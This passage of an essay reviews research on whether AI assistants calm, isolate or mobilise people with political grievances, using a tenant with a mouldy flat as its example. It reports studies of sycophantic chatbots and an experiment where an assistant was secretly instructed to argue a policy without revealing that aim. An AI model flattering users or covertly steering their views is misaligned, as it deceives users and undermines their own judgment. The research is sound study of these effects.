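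Assistants may encourage the personal comparison without any political slant, because each conversation usually involves one person and one flat. A question about getting rid of mould leads to advice about ventilation, which is often what the user needs. The tenant's son needs somewhere to sleep tonight, and a campaign could take a year. The advice turns a shared problem into a personal one only if it leaves her thinking that ventilation is the whole issue. If every flat on her side of the building is damp, one sentence suggesting she ask her neighbours would correct that impression. Without it, she could stay angry for months at herself for choosing the flat, or at her particular landlord, and never see a reason to join anyone else.

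### Small acts in place of larger ones

Slacktivism is a mocking name for easy displays of support, such as sharing a post or wearing a ribbon, by people who do nothing more demanding. Kristofferson, White and Peloza (2014), in *The Nature of Slacktivism*, tested whether a small act replaces a larger one. They had people make a token gesture for a cause, either in public or in private, and then asked them for more substantial help. People helped more after a private gesture than after a public one.

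Their explanation is that a public gesture satisfies people's wish to look good to others, which leaves them less reason to do more. A private gesture has no audience, so it mainly reminds people of their values, and they want to act consistently with them. The public gesture was less harmful when people already felt closely connected to the cause.

This weakens the suspicion that spending an evening drafting a letter with an assistant will satisfy the tenant's urge to act. Nobody else sees the draft, so it resembles a private gesture, which tends to lead to more help. But if the assistant acts as an audience and tells her that she is an inspiration to tenants everywhere, she may get some of the social credit of a public gesture before she has done anything. It is an open question whether an assistant's praise counts in this way. An unsent letter also differs from the gestures in these experiments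 because wearing a ribbon is already a small act of support, while writing a draft may only be preparation for one.

### When comfort helps people act

Many upset people don't act, although the case against comforting them rests on the assumption that they do. Claudia Landwehr and Christopher Ojeda (2021), in *Democracy and Depression*, found in European survey data that people with more symptoms of depression were less likely to vote. A tenant who cannot sleep, dreads opening her post and feels that everything is hopeless has a strong grievance but may not have the energy to attend a meeting. Comfort could help her to act. Exhaustion and despair may stop people from participating even when anger would motivate them, so an assistant that relieved only the despair could increase participation.

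Comfort can also help activists keep going. Paul Gorski and Cher Chen interviewed burnt-out campaigners for *Frayed All Over the Edges* (2015) and described burnout as a serious threat to movements because it drives people out of them. Some campaigners said their fellow activists treated looking after oneself as selfish. An organiser in that position might find it easier to admit her exhaustion to an assistant than to her committee. If the conversation helps her take a week off and come back, the movement loses a week of her work but keeps an organiser who might otherwise have quit.

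In one of the two studies in *The Emotional Cost of Political Engagement* (Walker, Son and colleagues, 2026), 113 Americans wrote diaries during the eight weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. Political engagement was associated with frequent, large swings in emotion rather than a lasting low mood, and these swings predicted greater anxiety. People who experience them may need help on bad days without needing to care less. Validating their feelings on those days, without trying to change their political complaint, might let them stay involved for longer, a benefit that a single laboratory session could not detect.

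Anger probably drives people to act and doesn't just accompany action. In van Zomeren and colleagues' analysis, studies that could show cause and effect, by changing people's sense of injustice or by following them over time, found almost the same correlation between perceived injustice and action as the other studies. Ford and Feinberg randomly assigned 922 people to watch either political television or something neutral. The political clips made people more upset, and those who were more upset felt more motivated to act. An assistant that endorses a user's anger could plausibly have a similar effect, which may be welcome if the complaint is sound and dangerous if it isn't.

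### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have let a chatbot respond to people's own political grievances and then measured whether they acted. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In its three experiments, with 1,358 people in total, short conversations with a language model made participants more supportive of refugees. One version, which used role-play, raised support by 9.7 percentage points. But the experiments measured attitudes to someone else's cause, and the conversations were meant to persuade people, not comfort them. The audit by Bisbee and colleagues recorded how often chatbots encouraged simulated users to act, so it could not measure whether real people would act.

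A direct test could recruit tenants who have waited months for a repair that the council is responsible for. Each would describe the problem to one of several versions of the same assistant, chosen at random:

- one that only gives facts about repairs
- one that also validates the tenant's feelings
- one that suggests seeing the problem in a less upsetting light
- one that agrees that the council is to blame
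- one that agrees and adds that complaining never works

Another group would write about the problem without an assistant, because putting a complaint into words may itself calm people or make them angrier. Half the people in every group would also see the name of a tenants' union and the date of its next meeting. This would show whether comfort reduces action in general or only when the reply doesn't mention a way to act.

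The researchers would measure anger, efficacy and identification with other tenants straight after the conversation, but the main outcome should be what people do, such as sending a formal complaint or turning up at the meeting. If the true effect of calming is as small as the 0.09 standard deviations that Ford and colleagues estimated, a reliable comparison between two versions would need roughly 1,900 people in each group. That is more than ten times as many as Ford and colleagues had, but an assistant's provider could easily find them. Once the study is over, everyone should receive full information about how to complain, so that nobody misses out on a repair because of the experiment.

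The timing of the measurement also matters. Researchers who measured action the same evening might count the calmer tenants as passive, when some of them had only decided to sleep first and knock on their neighbours' doors on Saturday.

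## Do chatbots take the place of the people who draw others into politics?

AI assistants seem to replace some contact between people. When regular ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks in 2026, they met more people in person and felt less lonely. It is much less clear whether the lost contact makes anyone less politically active, because research on chatbots and social life has mostly measured loneliness and well-being.

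People often take political action because someone they know asks them to. If the tenant with the mouldy flat takes her complaint to an assistant instead of a neighbour, neither has a chance to invite the other to a meeting.

### Media figures who answer back

In 1956, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how radio listeners and television viewers come to feel that they know the people they hear and watch. Researchers call this a parasocial relationship, meaning a person's bond with a media figure or character who does not know them. AURA Lab's *Parasocial interaction* gives the example of a viewer who talks back to a news anchor and trusts that anchor more than a stranger. Horton and Wohl based their idea on watching broadcasters at work, not on experiments.

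Unlike a news anchor, a chatbot can ask a user how their son slept. Grohol (2026), in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, points out that a romantic chatbot responds, adapts and seems to return the user's feelings, which may bring it closer to real intimacy than any earlier medium. The relationship is still one-sided, since the chatbot will never need practical help from the user, as a friend might need a lift to the hospital.

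*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested how such bonds develop. In the main experiment, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had adjusted some versions to seek a relationship, for example by joking and claiming to have feelings, and others to avoid one. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, people were enjoying the chatbot less, and the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. But they had become more attached to it and were sadder when conversations ended, especially with the relationship-seeking versions. The month of conversations did not measurably improve their psychological or social health. China already limits companion chatbots,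 partly to prevent this kind of dependence.

People liked the chatbot just as much whether or not it could remember earlier conversations. The topic mattered more. Participants whom Kirk and colleagues assigned to discuss personal and emotional matters came to rely on the chatbot about 9 points more than those assigned to discuss British policy debates. An assistant may therefore be more likely to become the tenant's confidant if she talks about her son's cough than if she debates housing policy, though her grievance involves both.

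### Why it matters who asks

Verba, Schlozman and Brady (1995) surveyed 15,053 Americans about their part in public life for *Voice and Equality*, then interviewed 2,517 of them in person. According to Wikisum's summary, *Brady, Verba, and Schlozman*, their explanation is that people stay out of politics because they can't take part, don't want to, or weren't asked. An assistant can help someone who doesn't know how to write to an official, but it is little use to someone who has never thought of writing because nobody suggested it.

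The sociologist Doug McAdam studied Freedom Summer, a 1964 campaign that brought volunteers, many of them white students from the North, to Mississippi to register black voters. The work was dangerous, and some applicants dropped out. McAdam compared the applications of 720 people who went with those of 241 who didn't. The volunteers belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work, and had more and closer ties to other participants. But they were not appreciably more committed to the cause, according to a passage from McAdam's book that appears in *Activism and social linkages*.

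These ties may not have caused people to go. Committed activists tend to make activist friends, and recruiters look for people who are likely to say yes. *Mobilizing on the Margin* tries to allow for this by comparing people who had been asked to take part with similar people who had not. Being asked still seemed to increase participation, more for activities outside elections than for campaign work, though it had little effect on donations. The effect was largest for people who were unlikely to be asked. This is weaker evidence than an experiment because the method can only account for differences that a survey records, but it suggests that people with few contacts have the most to lose if one of those contacts disappears.

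Social movement researchers now widely believe that protest spreads mainly through personal networks, as Walgrave and Wouters (2014) note in *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest*. The tenant's closest relationships may not be the most important ones for drawing her into protest. Her sister in another city can comfort her, while a neighbour she barely knows can tell her that his flat is damp too and that the tenants' union meets on Thursday. If an assistant replaced only her sister, the tenant might lose some affection but no opportunity to take part in politics.

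### What agreeable chatbots do to close relationships

In May 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues published the most direct test of whether a sycophantic chatbot competes with friends and family. Their five studies included 3,075 people in the United States. One is the test in which most people chose to keep talking to the agreeing chatbot, and the other four are in the table below. The figures in brackets are differences in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

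| Study | People | What they did | Main results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 228 | Rated the support they would want from either someone close to them or an AI system | They wanted more emotional support (0.77) and more recognition of their strengths (0.64) from a person, but about as much information from either |
| 2 | 391 | Discussed a personal situation once with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot | The sycophantic one gave more emotional support (0.54) and recognition (0.73), but was no more informative |
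| 3 | 592 | Had one such conversation, then imagined discussing the same situation with someone close | After the sycophantic chatbot, they expected to need more effort to be understood (0.18) and felt more strongly that they had talked about it enough (0.26) |
| 4 | 1,364 | Had 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had none | Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group had less of a preference for people over AI as advisers (0.19) and was less satisfied with its social life (0.20) |

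The feeling of having talked enough is the result that matters most for politics. A difference of 0.26 means that about 60% of people who used the sycophantic chatbot would feel more strongly that they had talked enough than the average person who used the neutral one. If the tenant feels she has talked enough about the mould, she may not mention it on the stairs.

Over three weeks, however, people who used the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others as people who used the neutral one. They enjoyed that time slightly less, rating their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70. Ibrahim and colleagues think friends and family seemed less satisfying by comparison, because people felt almost as well understood by the sycophantic chatbot as by the humans in their lives. A further experiment with 1,099 people found no sign, after a single conversation,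 that the chatbot had instead turned users against the people they were complaining about.

The neutral chatbot was also less affirming than most real products, because the researchers used a second step to remove validating language from its replies. An ordinary assistant would probably differ less from the sycophantic one than the neutral chatbot did. The group without a chatbot answered questions only at the start and end of the three weeks, so the weekly results measure the effect of a chatbot's sycophancy but not the effect of using a chatbot at all.

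### Loneliness, dependence and heavy use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment on ordinary ChatGPT use by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, who asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. The experiment had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

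By the end of the experiment, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. This is the experiment's best-known result, but it is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. A partner moving out, for example, could make someone both lonelier and more likely to spend evenings with a chatbot.

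The results of random assignment were less dramatic. At the same level of use, people assigned personal conversations became slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but less dependent on the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues instead found that emotional conversations increased reliance. The findings conflict, so it isn't clear that confiding in a chatbot always creates dependence. The two experiments measured dependence differently and compared personal conversations with different alternatives.

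Longer studies suggest that loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using them did not predict a loss of connection.

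Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a popular companion service, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the follow-up, those who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with other people in person (a correlation-like figure of −0.14 to −0.17, depending on the measure of involvement), and this largely accounted for their lower well-being. But the researchers measured chatbot use and time with people in the same follow-up survey, so they could not tell which came first. If users already had little contact with others before they started using a chatbot, it did not take the place of people who might have drawn them into politics.

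Experiments on whether chatbots relieve loneliness have had mixed results. De Freitas and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that people felt less lonely after each daily chatbot session over a week. A comparison group also became less lonely during the week, but the chatbot users were clearly less lonely than that group on four of the seven days. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week experiment with 296 new university students. Those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely, while those who texted a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the students did, but people were more likely to return another student's care. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the research, suggests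 that people need to give support as well as receive it. A tenants' group offers plenty of chances to give support, such as setting up chairs for a meeting or translating for a neighbor.

### Two weeks without AI

The strongest evidence that assistants displace human contact comes from an experiment in which people stopped using them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked whether participants had used their ChatGPT accounts on other devices.

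Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that went without AI for two weeks than in the group that went without it for one day, and in-person interactions rose by 0.18 standard deviations more. Both groups worked about the same number of hours. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

These people were not mainly using AI for company. About 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3% of the topics in the conversations they shared. When asked about their social lives afterwards, about 8% of the two-week group said they had turned to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some had asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues. Another 42% reported little or no change.

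The experiment has weaknesses. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for this. Participants knew how long they had gone without AI, which may have affected their answers. They had agreed to give it up for $40 a week, so people who felt they couldn't do without it probably didn't sign up. Someone who suddenly loses a familiar tool may also ask for more help than someone who never had it.

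Even so, a randomised experiment with real users is better evidence of cause than any of the surveys. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who used a sycophantic chatbot spent no less time with others than people who used a neutral one, while Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI increased contact with other people. Assistants may displace people mainly because they are useful, in which case making them less sycophantic would not bring that contact back.

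The extra contact may have had nothing to do with politics, since everyday requests, such as asking an aunt for a recipe, seldom lead to political action. Some might, though. A tenant who asks a neighbour how to get rid of mould could end up joining a rent strike if the neighbour has mould too. A repeat of the experiment could easily check this by asking participants whether anyone had invited them to a meeting or asked them to sign something, and whether they had invited or asked others.

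### Lonely people vote less but may protest more

If chatbots did make people lonelier, the political effect would not simply be passivity. Suhyen Bae's *Three Essays on the Political Consequences of Loneliness* (2025) finds in several large American surveys that lonely people are less likely to vote but more likely to protest, sign petitions and join boycotts. Bae suggests that they are more discontented with politics and may also want to feel part of something. In Britain, where Bae followed the same people over time, persistently lonely people were about three percentage points less likely to vote. They had less faith that the political system would respond to them, but no less confidence in their own ability to take part.

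Langenkamp, in *Lonely Hearts, Empty Booths?*, found that lonely people in Germany and the Netherlands were less likely to vote, partly because they felt less of a duty to do so. The analysis controlled for how often people saw friends, whether they belonged to clubs, and household size. Loneliness is a feeling that one's relationships fall short, and it is only loosely related to how many one has. In research that Langenkamp cites, social activity and close friendships accounted for only about 11% of the variation in loneliness.

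A chatbot could therefore make a user less lonely while leaving them with fewer people who might ask them to act. The tenant might feel better cared for and hear less about the union. If loneliness leads some people to protest, relieving it could also make them less likely to do so. That would be closer to pacification than any of the effects described in warnings that chatbots make users lonelier.

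All this assumes that loneliness affects political behaviour, but poor health or unemployment could make people both lonely and less likely to vote. Even if loneliness caused the whole three-point difference in Britain, chatbots would have to make many people lonely to change an election. If an extra 5% of the population became persistently lonely, turnout would fall by 0.15 points, about as much as Gentzkow estimated for one year of television. The studies of companion chatbots report on loneliness, well-being and social contact, but not on voting, protest or volunteering, so they don't offer a more direct figure.

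### Figures who mobilise and assistants that ask

One-sided bonds can also draw people into politics. In September 2024, the singer Taylor Swift sent her Instagram followers a link to the American government's voting website, and about 400,000 people used it within a day. That figure doesn't show how many of them voted, and many may have been registered already, but few neighbours could get that response. Politicians, talk-show hosts and influencers rely on the same kind of familiarity when they ask their audiences to donate or turn up.

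These figures ask something of their followers, and each follower knows that many others have received the same request. A companion chatbot usually makes no requests, except perhaps for another conversation, and its users don't form a crowd. A user's bond with the chatbot could still become politically powerful if it started making other requests.

An assistant might reach people whom human recruiters miss. In *Paths of Recruitment*, Nall, Schneer and Carpenter (2018) traced the routes of people collecting signatures against slavery in New York in 1839 and against the Iraq War in Wisconsin in 2005–06. The canvassers favoured people like themselves, even when this made their routes politically inefficient, and the authors warn that such habits may leave out poorer and less educated people. Assistants already talk to many of the people canvassers never visit, and *Mobilizing on the Margin*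 suggests that a request would affect them most.

Assistants can also encourage people to spend time with each other. In the text version of the experiment by Fang and colleagues, about 23% of ChatGPT's messages reminded users of the value of human connection and about 15% suggested social activities, according to an automated count. Other experiments have tested whether chatbots can persuade people to sign petitions.

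But a request from an assistant lacks much of what makes a friend's request hard to refuse. Research on political recruitment finds that recruiters succeed more often when they know a lot about the person and have some leverage over them. An assistant may know more about the tenant than anyone in her building, but it has less leverage over her because she can close the chat without embarrassment. If she tells her neighbour that she will come on Thursday and then stays at home, she will have to explain herself when they next meet.

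## Can chatbots change what people do politically, and how would the effects add up?

Chatbots can get people to sign political petitions, at least when researchers pay those people to chat. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants talked for about seven minutes to a leading AI model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. In most cases, the researchers told the model to persuade the person to sign a real petition, on a subject such as child poverty or facial recognition, and not to reveal that aim. A comparison group discussed something neutral, such as recycling. Everyone could then sign the petition on a separate website by entering their name and email address and agreeing to get updates from the campaign.

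The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. Those effects are at least as large as many that other researchers have found for doorstep canvassing and direct messages. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries little risk, while the tenant could lose her home in a rent strike. She could also close the chat if the chatbot began pushing a petition, whereas these participants were paid to keep talking.

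### Changing minds and getting people to act

The chatbot versions that most increased support for the petition were not consistently the ones that most increased signing. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 versions in the first experiment and eight in the second, and found almost no correlation between a version's effect on support and its effect on signing (0.05 and 0.18). With so few versions, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. The comparison is also between chatbot versions, not individuals, so a person's opinion could still affect whether they sign.

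Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points. A chatbot that could mix all the strategies did best, at 23.7 points. Stirring up empathy and moral outrage fell in between, so making people especially angry doesn't seem necessary to get them to take a small action.

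All eight strategies worked, and the differences between them were fairly small. One possible reason is that every version pressed people to sign. That would fit the evidence that people are more likely to take part in politics when asked, although the experiments did not test simply asking people to sign.

In an analysis they had not planned, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the petition, while the effect on opinions was concentrated among those who didn't. People who agree with a cause but haven't acted matter most for political passivity. The tenant already knows that mould is bad, but she might sign a petition about inspections if someone showed her one.

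These experiments tested whether chatbots could mobilise people. None of the chatbots was told to talk people out of signing, and we can't assume that they would have done that equally well. Discouraging people might be easier than encouraging them, because doing nothing takes less effort than acting. But a chatbot can only discourage people who would otherwise have acted, and there may be few of them. The experiments do suggest that if an assistant comforts the tenant and never mentions the petition, she misses encouragement that might have led her to act, even though the assistant hasn't discouraged her.

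### Voting and the feeling of having a say

Chatbots that provide election information seem to make people more interested in voting, but it is less clear that they get more people to vote, since people who intend to vote don't always do so. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment during the 2024 election with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Some used an AI voter guide built on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election website, while the others used whatever source they preferred. People who used the AI guide reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party.

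In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly gave 1,463 Californians either the state's official voter guide or a chatbot that answered questions from it. Chatbot users were 18% more accurate on detailed questions, spent 80% longer looking up an issue that mattered to them, and were 73% more likely to read about other ballot measures when given the chance. But the chatbot had no clear effect on whether people said after the election that they had voted. The comparison group also had good information, so the experiment shows only that the chatbot was no better than the 144-page guide at raising turnout, not that it had no effect.

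Voting advice applications, the online questionnaires that match people with parties, are a precedent. *The “opinion matching effect” (OME)* cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies, covering more than 70,000 users in nine countries, which found that these questionnaires increased turnout. But people who choose to fill one in may already have been more likely to vote.

British voters have also reported more encouragement than discouragement from ordinary chatbots. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 people just after the 2024 general election. Among those who had used chatbots for political information, 60% said this hadn't influenced whether they intended to vote. Of the rest, 79% felt encouraged to vote and 21% felt discouraged. However, people are not always good judges of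 what influenced them. The figures also don't cover users who discussed a grievance with a chatbot without thinking of it as politics.

In an experiment in Beijing, Liu, Chu and colleagues (2026, *How Do Government Chatbots With and Without Deployed Generative AI Influence Institutionalized Political Participation*) presented people with scenarios involving government service chatbots. When the chatbots used generative AI, people were more willing to take part in politics through official channels, but they had less political efficacy, the sense that they can understand and influence politics. Surprisingly, they found that this loss of efficacy increased people's willingness to participate.

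That reverses the usual link between efficacy and action. Perhaps people who feel less able to influence politics on their own rely more on the channels the government offers. If so, a government could boast of rising participation while its citizens felt less powerful. This is only one possible explanation. The experiment also measured what people said they would do after reading about a chatbot, not what they did.

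Two European projects address the same gap. Hoffmann's *Hey ChatGPT, Should I Vote or Abstain?* uses a January 2026 survey of 1,200 people in Germany to study whether chatbot use is associated with higher turnout. A survey like this will have trouble separating the effect of chatbots from the habits of the people who use them. *The power of conversation* (Greene, Balogh and Luxton, 2026) describes a University of Strathclyde experiment that gives people the same information about the European Parliament in either a friendly or a neutral tone, with or without the chance to ask further questions. The experiment measures political efficacy, people's sense that they can influence politics, so it could show whether friendliness alone changes that sense. Neither project's abstract reports results.

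### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

Few people use chatbots mainly for politics. In October 2026, 8% of American adults were using them to find information about the midterm elections (Van Green, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, 2026). About three-quarters of them wanted to know candidates' positions, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). In Britain, Luettgau and colleagues estimated that up to 13% of eligible voters used chatbots for politics before the 2024 election, but their question covered current affairs and political issues in general.

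Records of conversations also suggest that politics is a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. The share of conversations about politics rose by about 20% in states holding primary elections. A later analysis by Anthropic, which makes Claude, counted any conversation that touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and found that these made up 5.75% of conversations in one week in September. At most about one in ten Americans use Claude, so users of other assistants may differ.

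These figures probably miss many political grievances. The tenant's first message might be about removing black mould from a bedroom wall, which would look like a home repair question. More people use chatbots for emotional support than for elections. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that 10% of American adults used them for emotional support and 13% used them to get news.

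### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Politics seldom comes up in conversations with chatbots, so a company that secretly instructed its chatbot to promote a policy would struggle to convey the message. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* by building their own assistant, with web search, voice and other features of commercial products. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After the voters had spent four weeks getting used to the assistant, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups for the next eight weeks.

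One group's assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's existing view on universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. It could bring up the policy only when it fit naturally into a conversation about jobs, money or a similar subject, and at most once per conversation. The other participants had the same assistant without the instruction. At the end, some of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind.

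Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, that would have been a shift of about 1 percentage point from the covert argument and 21 points from the open conversation. The covert effect was barely statistically significant, and the 1-point shift could easily be due to chance.

The main difficulty was finding chances to bring up basic income. Velez and colleagues had chosen the policy because it relates to so many everyday subjects, but the assistant raised it in only 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, just a third of the people in the covert group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the platform, but 40% of the group still never encountered the policy. Other issues would have offered fewer chances, since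 immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

But lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. The hidden instruction gave about half of the group a persuasive conversation they would not otherwise have had, so its effect on those people was about twice the average, or 0.068 standard deviations. That is still only about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard over twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

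The rest of the gap probably arose because the assistant said less about basic income in covert conversations, typically 54 words compared with 212 in open ones. In an earlier test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, and instructing it to present social media favourably shifted their views by 0.17 standard deviations. Some of that shift lasted at least three weeks. So a hidden instruction can work when people discuss the subject, but they seldom discuss any particular political subject for long.

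The covert instruction also made people slightly more likely to think that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* that people who had come to see a chatbot as politically biased rated it as less persuasive. A company that made its assistant argue harder might therefore lose influence and customers.

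Velez and colleagues measured opinions rather than actions, and their assistant never asked anyone to do anything. The petition experiments suggest that changing minds and getting people to act are separate. If so, the small effect on opinions that Velez and colleagues found doesn't rule out a larger effect on behaviour.

### Soothing needs no particular topic

An assistant that soothes people might not have to wait for a particular topic, as one promoting basic income has to wait for a conversation about work or money. It can soothe anyone who is upset, whether they are complaining about a landlord, a hospital or a tax bill. It can also use the whole reply to soothe them, instead of fitting two sentences into a conversation about something else. All this is an inference, because nobody seems to have repeated the eight-week experiment with soothing in place of argument.

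Users may also be less likely to object to comfort than to open persuasion. Velez and colleagues used a reward model to predict how much people would like different replies to the same messages, and it gave lower scores to replies generated under the openly persuasive instruction. Comforting replies seem unlikely to be scored lower in the same way, since users generally like them. If so, a company could make its assistant more soothing without losing customers, and might do so simply to please them.

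There are good reasons to doubt the effect would be large, though. Soothing someone has political consequences only when their trouble has a political side, and most of what people discuss with assistants does not. A few kind words may also have as little effect as a passing mention of basic income. Instructions to be sycophantic don't always make a difference either. Luettgau and colleagues had 1,711 people research political issues with either ordinary GPT-4o or a version instructed to support the user's existing beliefs, and found no difference in how their beliefs changed.

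Even an uncommon subject can reach many people over time. Participants in the covert group had about 65 conversations each, partly because the researchers paid them to have at least ten a week, and so a policy that came up in only 3.4% of conversations eventually reached 60% of the group. Someone who talks to an assistant every day will probably mention a grievance against the authorities sooner or later, and a single conversation may matter a lot if it happens the evening before a tenants' meeting.

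### A hypothetical calculation

To estimate the effect on a population, we can multiply the share of adults who use assistants by the share of users who bring them a political grievance, and then by the change in those users' chance of acting. Only the share who use assistants is well known. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* shows that 51% of American adults did not use chatbots in February 2026, so about half did. We invented the other numbers in this table to show how the calculation works in a country with 100 million adults.

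| Scenario | Adults who use assistants | Users who raise a political grievance | Change in their chance of acting | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild soothing | 50% | 10% | 1 point lower | 50,000 fewer people act |
| Heavy use and strong soothing | 80% | 30% | 3 points lower | 720,000 fewer people act |
| Assistants mention ways to act | 50% | 10% | 5 points higher | 250,000 more people act |
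| Opposite effects | 50% | 10% | 2 points higher for 3 million angry users, 3 points lower for 2 million resigned users | No change in the total |

In the mild scenario, 5 million people take a grievance to an assistant, and 50,000 of them don't act when they otherwise would have. If the action is voting, turnout falls by 0.05 percentage points, about a third of the estimated effect of one year of early television. Hardly anyone would notice that, but losing 50,000 street protesters could seriously weaken a movement.

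The 5-point increase in the third scenario is about a quarter of the effect in the second petition experiment. Even this may be too high, because a passing suggestion is much weaker than seven minutes of determined persuasion, and many actions are harder than signing a petition.

The last scenario is the hardest to detect because the total stays the same when 60,000 angry people join and 60,000 resigned people drop out. A government that counted protesters would see no effect, though the crowd might now be less willing to compromise. A movement could also lose people who had little hope but would have come if a friend had asked.

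The result depends heavily on guesses. If our guesses for the share of users with a grievance and the change in their behaviour are each three times too high, the result is nine times too high. We also don't know whether the change in behaviour is positive or negative. The calculation is still useful for checking dramatic claims. Mild soothing could keep 5 million people at home only if everyone with a grievance were certain to act without an assistant and certain not to act with one.

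### How one person can stop a protest

The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but people considering a protest usually want to know who else is going. The sociologist Mark Granovetter built a simple model of this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before that person will join. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act alone, and someone with a threshold of 50 waits until 50 others have joined.

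Suppose 100 tenants are considering a protest outside the council offices, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The tenant with a threshold of 0 goes out alone. The tenant with a threshold of 1 sees one person there and joins. That makes two, which is enough for the next tenant, and this continues until all 100 are outside.

Now suppose an assistant soothes the tenant whose threshold was 1, raising that threshold to 2. The first tenant still goes out, but nobody else is willing to join just one person, and the protest fails. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, so a survey of the tenants' attitudes would show practically no change.

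The same small difference can start a protest. In the group that failed, two tenants now have a threshold of 2. If an assistant's encouragement lowers either tenant's threshold to 1, all 100 tenants end up protesting.

The effect also depends on whose threshold changes. If the tenant with a threshold of 60 had become slightly more cautious instead, the protest would still have reached 60 people. Some groups are also much less fragile. Suppose there are two tenants at every threshold from 0 to 49. The two with a threshold of 0 go out, which brings out everyone with a threshold of 1 or 2, and the crowd grows from 2 to 6, 14, 30, 62 and finally 100. It would still reach 100 if any one tenant became slightly more cautious.

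Real people care about who is protesting as well as how many, and they may see only part of the crowd. Nobody knows a population's thresholds in advance, so we can't tell from a small average effect whether the consequences will be small. A study might correctly find that an assistant hardly changes its users' willingness to act, but that small change could still prevent a particular protest or, in the other direction, set off one that nobody expected.

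Private conversations have a further disadvantage in this model. If the tenant tells only her assistant, and not her neighbour, that she will be there on Saturday, no one else knows to count her.

### Opinions that people hide

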